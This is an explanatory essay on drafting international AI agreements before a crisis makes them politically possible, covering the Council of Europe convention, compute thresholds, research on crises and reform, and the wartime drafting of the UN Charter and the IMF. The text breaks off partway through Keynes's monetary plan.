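# Preparing AI agreements before a crisis makes them possible

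## What it means to have an agreement ready

Preparing AI agreements in advance is a strategy in AI governance. Its advocates write treaty texts, work out inspection methods and design international institutions before governments are willing to adopt them, because they expect that willingness to come suddenly and not to last. They are waiting for a crisis, meaning a sudden, visible event that makes leaders see inaction as unacceptable. A crisis opens a window, a limited time in which previously blocked measures can pass. A ready draft, which some authors call an off-the-shelf agreement, is a treaty text or institutional plan written before there was the political will to adopt it.

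The strategy mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The more ambitious drafts also cover superintelligence, AI that would surpass humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and collects their arguments for international agreements rather than national laws alone. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably require several countries. Harm from AI crosses borders, and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety to keep up with each other.

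### From proposal to binding law

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and consent comes late in a long process. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has taken its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence through most of that process. The convention is the first international AI treaty designed to be legally binding. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, traced the process from the first proposal to the signatures. The most recent dates come from Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, as it stood on 23 October 2026.

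| Step | What happens | The Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Someone makes the case for a treaty and sketches its content | July 2019 (ministers make AI a priority) to December 2021 (an expert committee publishes possible elements of a text) |
| Mandate | Governments instruct a body to negotiate | June 2022 |
| Negotiation | Delegates bargain over the wording | In earnest from spring 2023 to March 2024 |
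| Adoption | The negotiating side fixes the final text | 17 May 2024 |
| Signature | States declare that they intend to join | From 5 September 2024; 21 signatories by October 2026 |
| Ratification | Each signatory completes its approval at home and commits itself | The EU on 15 May 2026; no one else by 23 October 2026 |
| Entry into force | The treaty starts to bind those that ratified it | Not yet |

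Many treaties stall between signature and ratification. A signature announces an intention, but the obligation comes only with ratification, which usually follows a vote in parliament. For the EU, the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The United States signed the convention on the first day but had not ratified it two years later.

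Entry into force then depends on a rule in the treaty itself. According to Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, this convention needs ratification by five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts toward the five but not the three. In late October 2026 the convention still needed four more ratifications, three of them from member states. Even if all four had arrived the next day, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

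The entire proposal stage can happen before a crisis. The Council of Europe's expert committee worked for more than two years before anyone had a mandate to negotiate, and its last report contained the building blocks of the eventual treaty. Law professors, think tanks and civil servants can do this kind of work at any time.

A mandate to negotiate is harder to get, because governments have to grant it. In September 2026 ministers and UN officials were still seeking one for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. At a forum in New York, they called on states to begin negotiations at a review conference that November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

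Good preparation also does not make the negotiation short. The Council of Europe's delegates began with a detailed outline and still needed 21 months from mandate to final text. Hoxtell reports that European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them negotiating instructions in November 2022. The two hardest disputes, over private companies and national security, were about what governments would accept. A ready draft can offer wording for each option in such a dispute, but someone with authority still has to choose one.

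Governments adopt, sign and ratify agreements, so these steps happen before a crisis only where governments are already willing. A conditional agreement partly avoids this problem because states sign in advance but the main obligations begin only when a stated event occurs. Drafters can also make entry into force quick by requiring few ratifications and a short wait. General treaty law also allows states to apply a treaty provisionally before it is formally in force, if they agree to.

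### Text, verification, institution, authority

"Ready" can mean four different things, then, and an agreement may be ready in one respect and hardly begun in another.

The most familiar part of a ready agreement is its text. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a proposed Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which even names Geneva as the site of the parties' annual meetings. The parties also need a way to verify that the others are keeping the agreement. In the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), UN advisers pointed to chips as a physical starting point, since a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. An agreement also needs an institution to run it. Scholefield and colleagues propose joining the AI safety institutes that several governments have already set up to test models into a network with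 the power to pause dangerous development. Finally, a government needs the authority and willingness to sign, which the European Commission lacked for most of 2022 while everyone else was negotiating.

An agreement's text, verification and political authority differ greatly in how much effort they take to prepare and how long they stay usable. A few people can write a text in months. Verification is slower, because it may need equipment that does not exist yet and access that companies and states do not now give. Regulators in the EU, the United States and China now rely partly on developers' own reports, which the United Nations advisers concluded do not replace outside checks. Political authority hardly lasts at all. American negotiators based their position on the Council of Europe convention on an executive order by President Biden, which the Trump administration later rescinded.

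The convention shows that having an agreement ready takes more than a finished text. Its wording has been final since March 2024. It also provides for an institution, a Conference of the Parties that will review how states carry it out, but it lacks ratifications.

### Compute and compute thresholds

Most draft agreements on frontier AI rely on one measurable quantity, training compute. Developers train an AI model by running enormous amounts of data through computers, which adjust the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Training compute is the total number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A compute threshold is a limit stated in FLOP, and the rule applies only to models trained with more than that amount.

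Compute limits are written as powers of ten, which makes it easy to miss how far apart they are. Each step up in the exponent means ten times as much computation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, running continuously at full speed, would reach 10^21 FLOP in a little under twelve days. To reach 10^25, it would need more than 300 years, or 10,000 such chips would have to work together for the same twelve days. A limit of 10^21 therefore affects anyone who can run one powerful chip for about twelve days, while a limit of 10^25 affects organisations that can fill a data centre.

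Existing and attempted laws set training-compute thresholds at the high end of the range. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as carrying systemic risk. Biden's executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have started at the same figure. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds. Miotti and Wasil chose 10^21, others chose 10^23 or 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI chose 10^25, a 10,000-fold range. Several drafts set more than one threshold, requiring audits above the first and allowing development above a higher one only in a joint international laboratory. One draft, by Tolga Bilge, forbids training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, only two and a half times the EU's threshold.

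Regulators can use training compute as a proxy for danger partly because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. Compute is also practical to regulate because it comes from physical chips that inspectors can find and count and that suppliers can withhold, whereas nobody has a standard measure for the quality of training data or a reliable way to predict what a model will be able to do. Researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler describe compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for identifying models that deserve a closer look through tests and audits.

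The filter has known faults. The link between compute and capability is only a pattern that researchers have observed. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given capability requires, so a fixed limit lets through increasingly capable models. Miotti and Wasil propose reviewing the limit at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler think it may need revising every couple of months. Experts also disagree about whether to count only the main training run or to add later refinement of the model and even the computing it uses once it is in service. A treaty has to settle that question, or two states can honestly report different totals for the same model.

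### The rules in December 2026

No binding international agreement limits frontier AI. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it is the law of one bloc. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has counted more than 1,300 national and international AI policies, and Hoxtell notes that the vast majority are non-binding frameworks.

The Council of Europe convention will be binding once it enters into force, but it would not fill the gap. It requires states to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, to assess risks, and to give people a way to challenge decisions that an AI system made or shaped. It contains no compute threshold. According to the Council of Europe's summary, parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all.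 It also does not cover research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, which excludes much of what a frontier laboratory does before it releases a model.

Each party may either apply the convention's provisions directly to private companies or take "other measures" to the same end. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the principles and obligations to private actors, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures. China has not signed the convention.

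Outside the convention, the United States and China have a dialogue on AI but no binding agreement. On 9 November 2026 the French presidency (Élysée) published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits policymakers, researchers and developers to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026); the French safety group CeSIA objected that the document lacks enforcement power. The call is a declaration, so it needs no ratification and imposes no legal duties.

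Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The Council of Europe took 23 months from mandate to adoption, with a fairly like-minded group of states and without trying to restrict anyone's most advanced models. Reaching a worldwide agreement within a year would probably require starting from a nearly finished text.

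Advocates of ready drafts doubt that appeals of this kind will be enough. A state that accepts limits immediately loses advantage over its rivals, while the disaster it helps to avert remains hypothetical. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London international affairs institute Chatham House, says the result may be that rapid progress becomes politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore.

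This strategy raises two worries wherever it is used. Frightened governments may accept rules that restrict far more than the danger warrants and then find them hard to remove. And if leaders adopt whatever text is already drafted, the few people who wrote it will have settled questions that most of the affected countries never had a chance to discuss.

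## How a crisis turns a waiting proposal into law

The idea is usually traced to a short passage by the American economist Milton Friedman. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Friedman argued for a much smaller state, when few intellectuals agreed with him. Twenty years later he added a preface in which he considered what a book like his was good for. He thought public opinion had changed because of people's experience of inflation, high taxes, the Vietnam War and disappointing social programmes, rather than because of books. In his view, this change was why Barry Goldwater lost the 1964 presidential election overwhelmingly and Ronald Reagan won in 1980 with essentially the same programme.

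A book could keep an option available. Friedman thought that governments were subject to a "tyranny of the status quo", and that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change. He thought that what people do in the crisis depends on the ideas "lying around". He saw his job as developing alternatives and keeping them alive until politicians had to act.

The passage claims that nothing important changes without a crisis, and that the ideas available at the time shape the response. The second claim justifies writing treaties early. Advocates of ready drafts don't need the first, which is very strong.

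Friedman applied the idea himself after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. Three months after the storm, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the ruin of the city's schools was a tragedy and also an opportunity. He wanted the government to give families vouchers for private schools instead of rebuilding the public system, a proposal he had first published in the 1950s. Within 19 months, privately run charter schools had almost completely replaced the city's public schools. Charter schools run on public money, so the new system only resembled the one Friedman had proposed.

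In *The Shock Doctrine*, the Canadian journalist Naomi Klein treats New Orleans as one case of a deliberate strategy. In her account, free-market economists stockpile ideas, wait for a disaster, and push through rapid, irreversible changes while people are still too shocked to resist. Her other cases include Chile after Pinochet's coup, Iraq after the invasion, and Sri Lanka after the 2004 tsunami. She writes that the people with a plan want a clean slate, although most survivors want to repair what they had.

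The libertarian writer Johan Norberg, in *The Klein Doctrine*, replied that Friedman was only observing that people change their ways when the old ways fail. Friedman wanted governments to announce anti-inflation plans in great detail beforehand, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy of disorientation. According to Norberg, Friedman's involvement in Chile consisted of six days of lectures, one 45-minute meeting with Pinochet and one letter. He also points out that Klein relies on examples and offers no broad statistical evidence.

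Norberg is probably right about what the 1982 passage meant, but Klein's worry doesn't depend on Friedman's motives. Any group that arrives with a finished plan has an advantage over a public that has had no time to think. People who detest Friedman's politics also accept that crises favor prepared plans. In Pluralistic's *Ideas Lying Around* (2023), Cory Doctorow calls Friedman a monster who "wasn't wrong about this".

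### From the event to the law

Six things happen between a crisis and a new law, and a proposal can fail at any of them.

Attention rises first, and it follows news coverage more closely than it follows harm. Mass shootings accounted for about 0.13% of gun deaths in the United States between 1989 and 2014, yet *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) estimated that each death in a mass shooting led to far more gun bills than a death in an ordinary homicide. Poliquin and colleagues noted in their slides on the study that disaster relief depends on press coverage as well as need. A serious event that gets little coverage may therefore create no opportunity to pass a law. This could easily happen with an AI failure that is slow, technical or hidden inside a company.

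Next, opposition weakens, because blocking action now looks irresponsible. It doesn't weaken when the opponents hold power and have their own explanation of the event. Governments can also draw the opposite lesson from the one the drafters expected. After an AI disaster, a state might speed up its own programme to avoid depending on a rival's.

A crisis shortens the time for drafting. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its response to the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy. If a government appoints a long inquiry instead, others have time to write new proposals, and a draft prepared before the crisis loses its advantage.

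Officials in a crisis are short of time, so they use existing text. They may not know that a prepared draft exists, or may find that it does not fit their legal system, and the text closest to hand is often the current policy. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* that disasters give leaders a reason to restore order, which can mean reaffirming the rules they already had.

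Someone with influence must also present the text as the answer to what has just happened. This is difficult when people dispute the cause or the draft addresses a different one. For example, it would be hard to win support for a limit on training compute after an accident with a small, cheap model. Preparation can help the sponsor as well as the drafter. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected supporters of stricter gun laws to be better prepared with specific policies each time the issue returned to the news.

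Finally, the window closes when attention moves on, interest groups recover or another crisis takes over. An emergency decree may need only a signature, but ratifying a treaty can take years, as with the Council of Europe's AI convention.

A ready draft helps mainly in the middle of this sequence, when officials are short of time and looking for a text. It does little to attract attention or weaken a determined opponent, and it cannot make the political opportunity last through ratification.

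### The Chatham House argument

Chatham House applied this reasoning to AI in March 2026. Its researchers think the present deadlock comes from countries' interests and that better-designed summits will not fix it. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and training processes. Many other countries care more about access to AI than about restricting it. A crisis could change these calculations, though the researchers call preparing for one "explicitly second-best" to governing AI in advance.

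They name four factors that decide whether a crisis leads to effective rules:

- Framing: whether leaders treat the event as an isolated failure or as a shared international threat.
- Legitimate authority: whether someone can decide quickly and have others accept the decision.
- Existing pathways: whether there are already mandates, forums or emergency procedures to use.
- Aligned incentives: whether the main players have enough common interest to keep a reform going once the urgency has passed.

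They then compare three crises, which they chose because the responses differed.

In the financial crisis of 2007–08, all the major economies faced failing banks and frozen credit at the same time, so they had similar reasons to cooperate. Experts understood how the trouble spread from bank to bank. Central banks and finance ministries already had the powers and staff to respond, and the G20, a group of large economies, gave them a place to coordinate. Governments then turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and adopted the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Chatham House concludes that an economic or infrastructure crisis that hurts all major powers equally offers the best prospects for comprehensive rules. It adds that poorer countries had little say in the new rules, though the crisis had hit them too.

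WannaCry, a ransomware program that locked files and demanded payment, was a much smaller crisis. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted more than a third of the trusts that run Britain's National Health Service. By that evening a security researcher had stopped its spread by buying a domain name. Britain reorganised its response to cyber emergencies afterwards, but little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. Chatham House takes the episode as a sign that narrow technical crises may be easier to coordinate on, since experts can lead without top-level political negotiation. The attack also helped to clarify that hospitals are off limits in cyberspace, which gave new weight to norms that UN experts had developed as early as 2015.

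Chatham House concludes from COVID-19 that a crisis's scale and urgency are not enough to make governments cooperate. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. Even so, governments improvised separately, competed for vaccines and quarrelled over where the virus came from. In many countries, expert advice became a partisan issue. The World Health Organization could declare an emergency but had no enforcement powers, and the later Pandemic Agreement left important commitments non-binding.

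The financial crisis suggests that a broad crisis that hits every major power is best for governance, while WannaCry suggests that a narrow one is. COVID-19 hit every major power but led to little new governance. Chatham House explains this with further conditions, such as a clear cause and trusted experts, but a scheme with four factors and only three cases could explain almost any outcome. The factor of existing institutions is especially vague. The World Health Organization existed before the pandemic and had an emergency procedure, which it used. If observers call an institution strong only after it has coped with a crisis, its strength can't explain why it coped.

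The cases also support preparing institutions more strongly than they support drafting treaties. In 2008, governments already had central banks with emergency powers and a forum of finance officials, and Chatham House does not mention a waiting treaty text. That supports paying for testing institutes and crisis contacts in advance.

### Do crises cause reform?

The claim that crises lead to reform risks being circular. If commentators call an event a crisis because reform followed it, crises will always seem to cause reform. The usual definition makes this mistake easy because it defines a crisis as an event that makes leaders treat inaction as too damaging, which is already a step towards reform. Friedman's inclusion of "perceived" crises makes it easier still, because almost any reform has supporters who perceived a crisis beforehand.

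A fair test has to define the crisis without looking at what came next. Economists have done this for market reforms, with mixed results. *Do Crises Induce Reform?* (Easterly and Drazen, 2001) compared extreme episodes with moderately bad ones. Economies did better after extremely high inflation than after moderately high inflation. The same was true of the black-market premium, the gap between the official and the street price of foreign currency. But there was no similar pattern for large budget deficits, large external deficits or shrinking economies. This evidence is indirect, because a better economy afterwards doesn't prove that the government reformed anything. Some of the studies reviewed in *Crises, Reforms and Ideology* (Fidrmuc and Mayes) looked at reform more directly, and Bruno and Easterly found that privatisation and the opening of markets tended to follow high inflation.

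*Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021), a later and larger study, found the opposite. It examined banking crises, debt defaults and years with inflation of 20% or more in 70 countries from 1973 to 2006, and measured reform with seven indices of market liberalisation, each running from 0 to 1. It used difference-in-differences to compare how policy changed in countries during the five years from the start of a crisis with how it changed elsewhere over the same period.

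None of the seven indices rose significantly after a crisis, and three fell. Openness to foreign capital dropped by 0.05 points, about 9% of its average level. No index changed significantly in democracies, but four fell by 0.06 to 0.08 points in autocracies, perhaps because rulers who feared losing power protected the businesses that supported them.

This is bad news for Friedman's free-market programme, but less so for his claim that governments in a crisis turn to the ideas already available. The indices mostly count freer markets as reform, so they would usually score new controls after a bank collapse as a step backwards. Gokmen and colleagues also found that large moves away from liberalisation became more likely after crises. Governments did change policy, then, but often by adopting available ideas that Friedman opposed.

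The study by Nohrstedt and colleagues is more relevant to the question of ready texts. In 2005 governments adopted the Hyogo Framework for Action, a UN plan for reducing disaster risk, and then scored their own progress on 22 key activities from 1 to 5. Nohrstedt and colleagues compared 85 countries' scores for 2007–2011 with those for 2011–2015 to see whether scores rose more where floods, storms and other disasters in the first period had been unusually frequent or severe by each country's own standards.

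Most countries' scores improved, but those with worse disasters did not improve more; the relationship was very weak and slightly negative. Chile and Japan had comparably severe disasters relative to their own past, yet Chile's score rose by 0.85 points and Japan's hardly moved. The scores are self-reported and the periods are short, so the study could have missed real effects. Still, each of these governments already had an agreed list of measures when disaster struck, and on average the disaster did not make them use it more.

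Luca and colleagues compared gun bills and enacted gun laws in US states before and after mass shootings with those in other states. A shooting led to 15% more gun bills in the following year, about 2.4 extra bills in an average state. It had no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened gun rules. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws that loosened the rules roughly doubled.

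The study cannot detect national responses to a shooting, and its finding about loosening and tightening rests on only the 37% of laws that two independent readers classified the same way. But it shows that a crisis can create an opportunity for new laws without determining which ones pass. Shootings brought a surge of proposals on both sides, and the extra laws came from the side that already controlled the legislature.

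All of this work concerns national policy. A treaty on frontier AI would need several governments to act at the same time, which ought to be harder. But nothing in these data resembles an AI disaster that frightens Washington and Beijing equally. None of the four studies compares crises in which a draft was ready with crises in which it was not, so the effect of preparation itself remains untested.

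### The drafts nobody remembers

The historical examples that advocates cite are biased toward success, because people remember the drafts that governments adopted and overlook the rest. Chatham House observes that prepared treaties and amendments "sit patiently in government offices worldwide". Governments eventually adopted its main example, an amendment on refrigerant gases, in 2016, but nobody knows how many other drafts are still waiting.

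Every treaty was once a draft, so a search for drafts behind successful treaties will always find them. A useful count would instead list all the drafts that existed in a given year and record what became of each.

Two rough counts of this kind exist. In 1962 Friedman listed fourteen government activities that he considered unjustified. Two decades later, he reckoned that only one of them, the military draft, had ended, and that the country had moved further from his position on many of the others. In the gun study's data, state legislators introduced 20,409 gun bills between 1990 and 2014 and passed 3,199 gun laws, or about one for every six bills. That rate probably overstates how often ready drafts become law, since each bill already had a legislator willing to introduce it, and most draft AI treaties have no government behind them.

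The choice of which crises to study has the same bias. Events that frightened experts but changed nothing rarely become case studies, though COVID-19 is an exception because it is too large to overlook.

Drafting can be worthwhile even if few drafts succeed, because writing a text takes little effort compared with the harm it might prevent, and one success could make up for many failures. This depends on how much a draft changes the odds of success, and whether it raises or lowers them.

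### What preparation is worth

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an AI crisis serious enough to open a window. Without a ready draft, the chance that governments respond with a good agreement is 5%. With one, it is 20%. Preparation then adds

0.30 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.045,

or 4.5 percentage points. The overall chance of a good agreement rises from 1.5% to 6%. That is four times as high, and it still leaves a 94% chance of ending up without one.

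The sum so far ignores bad agreements. A ready draft might make these likelier too, because frightened leaders could adopt a flawed text that they would otherwise have had no time to write. Suppose the draft raises the chance of a bad agreement after a crisis from 10% to 20%. That adds 3 percentage points of risk, and whether the draft is still worth having depends on how much harm a bad agreement does compared with the benefit of a good one. Call that ratio *h*. The net gain is

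0.30 × (0.15 − *h* × 0.10).

| Chance of a bad agreement after a crisis | Harm of a bad agreement, relative to the benefit of a good one | Net gain from preparing, in points of a good agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | Any | +4.5 |
| Rises from 10% to 20% | Half as large | +3.0 |
| Rises from 10% to 20% | Equal | +1.5 |
| Rises from 10% to 20% | Twice as large | −1.5 |
| Falls from 20% to 10% | Equal | +7.5 |

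The gain disappears when a bad agreement does one and a half times as much harm as a good one does good. Chatham House expects governments that improvise to produce badly designed rules, so preparation should make bad agreements rarer. The last row is closest to this view, while Klein's account of crises is closer to the rows above it.

The 30% chance of a crisis affects the size of the result but not whether it is positive or negative. Someone who thinks a crisis is nearly certain has a stronger reason to prepare a sound draft and an equally strong reason to worry about a poor one.

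The selection problem affects the most important input, the benefit of a draft. Anyone who estimates that benefit from well-known successes will probably set it too high. If a draft actually raises the chance of a good agreement only from 5% to 8%, preparation adds 0.9 points instead of 4.5. If the chance of a bad agreement still rises from 10% to 20%, drafting does more harm than good when a bad agreement is more than 30% as harmful as a good one is beneficial.

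## Planning the United Nations and Bretton Woods during the war

The most famous successful agreements drafted in advance date from the Second World War. Allied officials designed the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank while the fighting continued, and all three agreements were in force by the end of 1945. These cases only partly fit the idea of a ready draft. The war lasted for years, so governments could plan during the crisis itself, and they already wanted an agreement by the time officials wrote the decisive texts.

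### The American drafts

Planning began before the political will existed. The Council on Foreign Relations (1946), a private institute in New York, started helping the State Department with post-war studies in September 1939, the month war broke out in Europe. Meisler (2011) recounts in *United Nations* that, before the United States entered the war, President Roosevelt asked his Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, for a team of peace planners. Roosevelt was more careful in public. Churchill was willing to mention an international organisation in the Atlantic Charter, the joint statement of principles the two leaders issued in August 1941, but Roosevelt refused because isolationist feeling was still strong and the Senate had rejected the League of Nations after the previous war.

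Roosevelt wanted options from his planners more than a single scheme. According to Barnes in *Architects of Occupation*, he hoped in 1942 that their work would give him a basket of plans.

Leo Pasvolsky, Hull's special assistant, led much of this work. He argued in a memorandum to Hull (Pasvolsky, 1943, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, Conferences at Washington and Quebec, 1943*) that the allies should build their joint machinery during the war, since the ties between them would loosen as the war neared its end. He also warned that both large and small countries were uneasy about how Washington had handled relief, food and monetary questions, on which it had taken the initiative alone.

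The same memorandum contains an early form of the Security Council's voting rule. In the League's council, any member could generally block a decision. Pasvolsky described a compromise in which a majority would decide, as long as it included all the permanent members. Each great power would have a veto, and the smaller members could block a decision only by acting together. He noted that this required somewhat more elected seats than permanent ones. The Security Council of 1945 had five permanent seats and six elected ones.

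Between 9 and 23 December 1943, a small group in the State Department met ten times and turned the studies into a plan. Hull sent it to Roosevelt six days later in the *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt* (1943). The plan already had an executive council, a general assembly, a court, and agencies for economic and social matters and for trusteeship. Where the drafters could not agree, they wrote alternatives in brackets. For example, one alternative required the consent of every permanent council member for enforcement, and another required only three-quarters of them.

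Hull told Roosevelt that the whole plan assumed that the four major powers would consider themselves morally bound not to go to war with each other or anyone else, and that each would keep forces and be willing to use them against aggression. Roosevelt approved the plan in general terms on 3 February 1944.

### From Dumbarton Oaks to San Francisco

In July 1944 the United States sent Britain and the Soviet Union a fuller draft. *The Department of State to the Soviet Embassy* (1944) offered to discuss any or all parts of it at a meeting in Washington. British officials had been working on detailed plans of their own since January, and a Soviet commission had produced several papers before Moscow submitted its own memorandum in August.

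The talks took place at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, from 21 August to 7 October. Soviet negotiators had wanted the organisation to deal only with security and leave economic and social questions to other bodies, but they gave way and also accepted the name United Nations. A joint drafting group worked on the wording and, according to State Department records, rewrote a paragraph of the American text. China joined only after the Soviet delegation had finished, because the Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and refused to sit with the Chinese. Meisler writes that by then China's chief delegate could do little but agree.

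The resulting proposals left some of the hardest questions open. The three powers agreed that permanent members of the Security Council needed a veto, but not on whether a member could use it in a dispute to which it was itself a party. Moscow also wanted a seat in the General Assembly for each of its 16 republics. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled both questions at Yalta in February 1945. The Soviet Union got three seats. The voting formula, as the United Nations' *Origin and Evolution* reproduces it, had three parts:

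- Procedural decisions needed any seven of the council's eleven votes.
- All other decisions needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members.
- In decisions on the peaceful settlement of a dispute, a party to the dispute had to abstain.

The sponsors sent this formula out with the invitations to San Francisco, where delegates from 50 countries met from 25 April to 26 June 1945. The agenda was the Dumbarton Oaks text, with the sponsors' additions and other governments' comments. Each delegation had one vote, and substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority. The great powers also met separately. The State Department's *Introductory note by the Editor* counts 12 meetings of the "Big Four" and 29 of the "Big Five", which included France.

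Most of the structure came through intact, and the conference added a good deal to it.

| Subject | Dumbarton Oaks proposals, 1944 | Charter, 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Eleven members, five of them permanent | Same |
| Veto | Left open, then settled at Yalta | Yalta formula, unchanged |
| Principal organs | Four | Six, adding the Economic and Social Council and the Trusteeship Council |
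| General Assembly | Could discuss peace and security and recommend measures, within limits | Could discuss anything within the scope of the Charter |
| Human rights | Mentioned in the chapter on economic and social cooperation | Among the organisation's basic purposes |
| Colonies and other dependent territories | Nothing | A trusteeship system and a declaration on territories without self-government |
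| Self-defence | No clause | A right to individual and collective self-defence until the Security Council acts |
| Use of members' troops | The Security Council decides | A country asked for troops may join the decision on how to use them |

Smaller states were responsible for some of these changes. Canada proposed the rule on troops. Latin American governments had met in Mexico City before the conference and asked for a stronger General Assembly. They also wanted the self-defence clause, partly to protect their own regional pact. Several delegations insisted that the ban on force mention territorial integrity and political independence. The great powers proposed many of the other additions, including most of the human rights language, after hearing what other countries wanted. They and Australia supplied the working paper on trusteeship, and the committee then added "independence" to the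 goals of trusteeship.

In committee, the conference also turned down its sponsors' proposal that the General Assembly elect four deputies to the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation.

It was a different matter when a proposal touched the great powers' control over force:

- Australia wanted any seven votes to be enough for decisions on peaceful settlement, so that one power could not block mediation. The conference rejected this.
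- New Zealand proposed that all members undertake to resist aggression together. It won considerable support but fell short of two-thirds.
- The Philippines asked for every member's military chiefs to sit on the committee that would advise on the use of force. The conference kept it to the permanent members.
- Egypt wanted the General Assembly to be able to end a trusteeship and declare a territory ready for independence. The proposal failed.
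- Several countries hoped that a later conference could revise the veto without the permanent members' unanimous consent. The Charter provides for a review conference, but all five must ratify any change it recommends.

Smaller states put 23 questions about the veto to the sponsors, who answered on 7 June. The sponsors pointed out that the permanent members had already had a veto in the League, and that the new rule took it away only from the other members. They also said that great powers could not be expected to act in such a serious matter on a decision they had not agreed to. Procedural questions were exempt from the veto, but if members disagreed about whether a question was procedural, the veto applied to that decision too.

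A disagreement between the great powers nearly ended the conference. Soviet Foreign Minister Molotov maintained that a permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute. Drafting alone could not have resolved this. President Truman sent Roosevelt's former adviser Harry Hopkins to Moscow, where Stalin called the matter insignificant and accepted the American position.

US Senator Tom Connally then told the smaller states that they could defeat the veto, but that doing so would tear up the Charter. He ripped up his copy of the draft to make the point. By Meisler's count, only 20 of the 50 delegations voted to keep the veto formula, the most important rule in the Charter, while 10 voted against, 15 abstained and five were absent. The Nation's *San Francisco Conference* compared the conference to a tug-of-war between five large states and a crowd of small ones, though some of the small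 ones pulled alongside their patrons.

The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2, a month after the signing. Haynes and Ignatieff, in *Mobilizing Public Support for the United Nations*, describe a nationwide State Department campaign to win over the public and Congress, and Meisler reports that more than 80% of Americans supported the Dumbarton Oaks plan by early 1945. Roosevelt had also put senators from both parties on the US delegation.

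The Charter needed ratification by the five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories, or 24 of 46. It had exactly enough ratifications on 24 October, 120 days after the signing ceremony. The signatories had already begun building the institution. A preparatory commission met on 27 June, the day after they signed, and its committees later drew up rules, budgets and staffing plans.

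Ready-made text also helped at the lower levels. A committee of jurists from 44 countries drafted the statute of the new International Court of Justice in twelve days by revising the League-era court's statute article by article. Where they disagreed, such as on whether states should have to accept the court's jurisdiction, they submitted alternative texts to the conference.

The provision for armed forces depended most on Hull's two assumptions, and it was the part of the design that worked worst. The Charter required members to negotiate agreements "as soon as possible" to put forces at the Security Council's disposal, but they never concluded any. Once the United States and the Soviet Union became rivals, neither would help the other build a common force.

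### Keynes, White and the International Monetary Fund

The monetary plans started from the problem of countries running short of foreign money because they import more than they export. In the 1930s many governments had responded by cutting imports, devaluing their currencies or restricting payments, which passed the trouble on to their trading partners. John Maynard Keynes, an economist advising the British Treasury, began drafting a remedy in 1941. Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury began his own soon afterwards, and both governments published their plans in April 1943.

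Keynes proposed a clearing union, in effect a bank for central banks. Each country would have an account in a new international unit called bancor. If Britain bought $100 million more from the United States than it sold there, the union would deduct that amount from Britain's account and add it to America's. No country would have to pay in money first, because one country's surplus would automatically finance another's deficit. A quota based on pre-war trade would limit each country's overdraft.

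Keynes wanted countries with surpluses to help correct the imbalance. Under his plan a country paid 1% a year on any balance above a quarter of its quota, and another 1% on the part above half, whether it was in credit or in debt. A country with a quota of $400 million and a credit of $300 million would therefore pay

1% × $200 million + 1% × $100 million = $3 million

a year for selling too much and buying too little. The charge was small, but a large surplus also obliged a country to discuss remedies with the union, such as lowering its tariffs or raising the value of its currency. It kept the final say over what to do.

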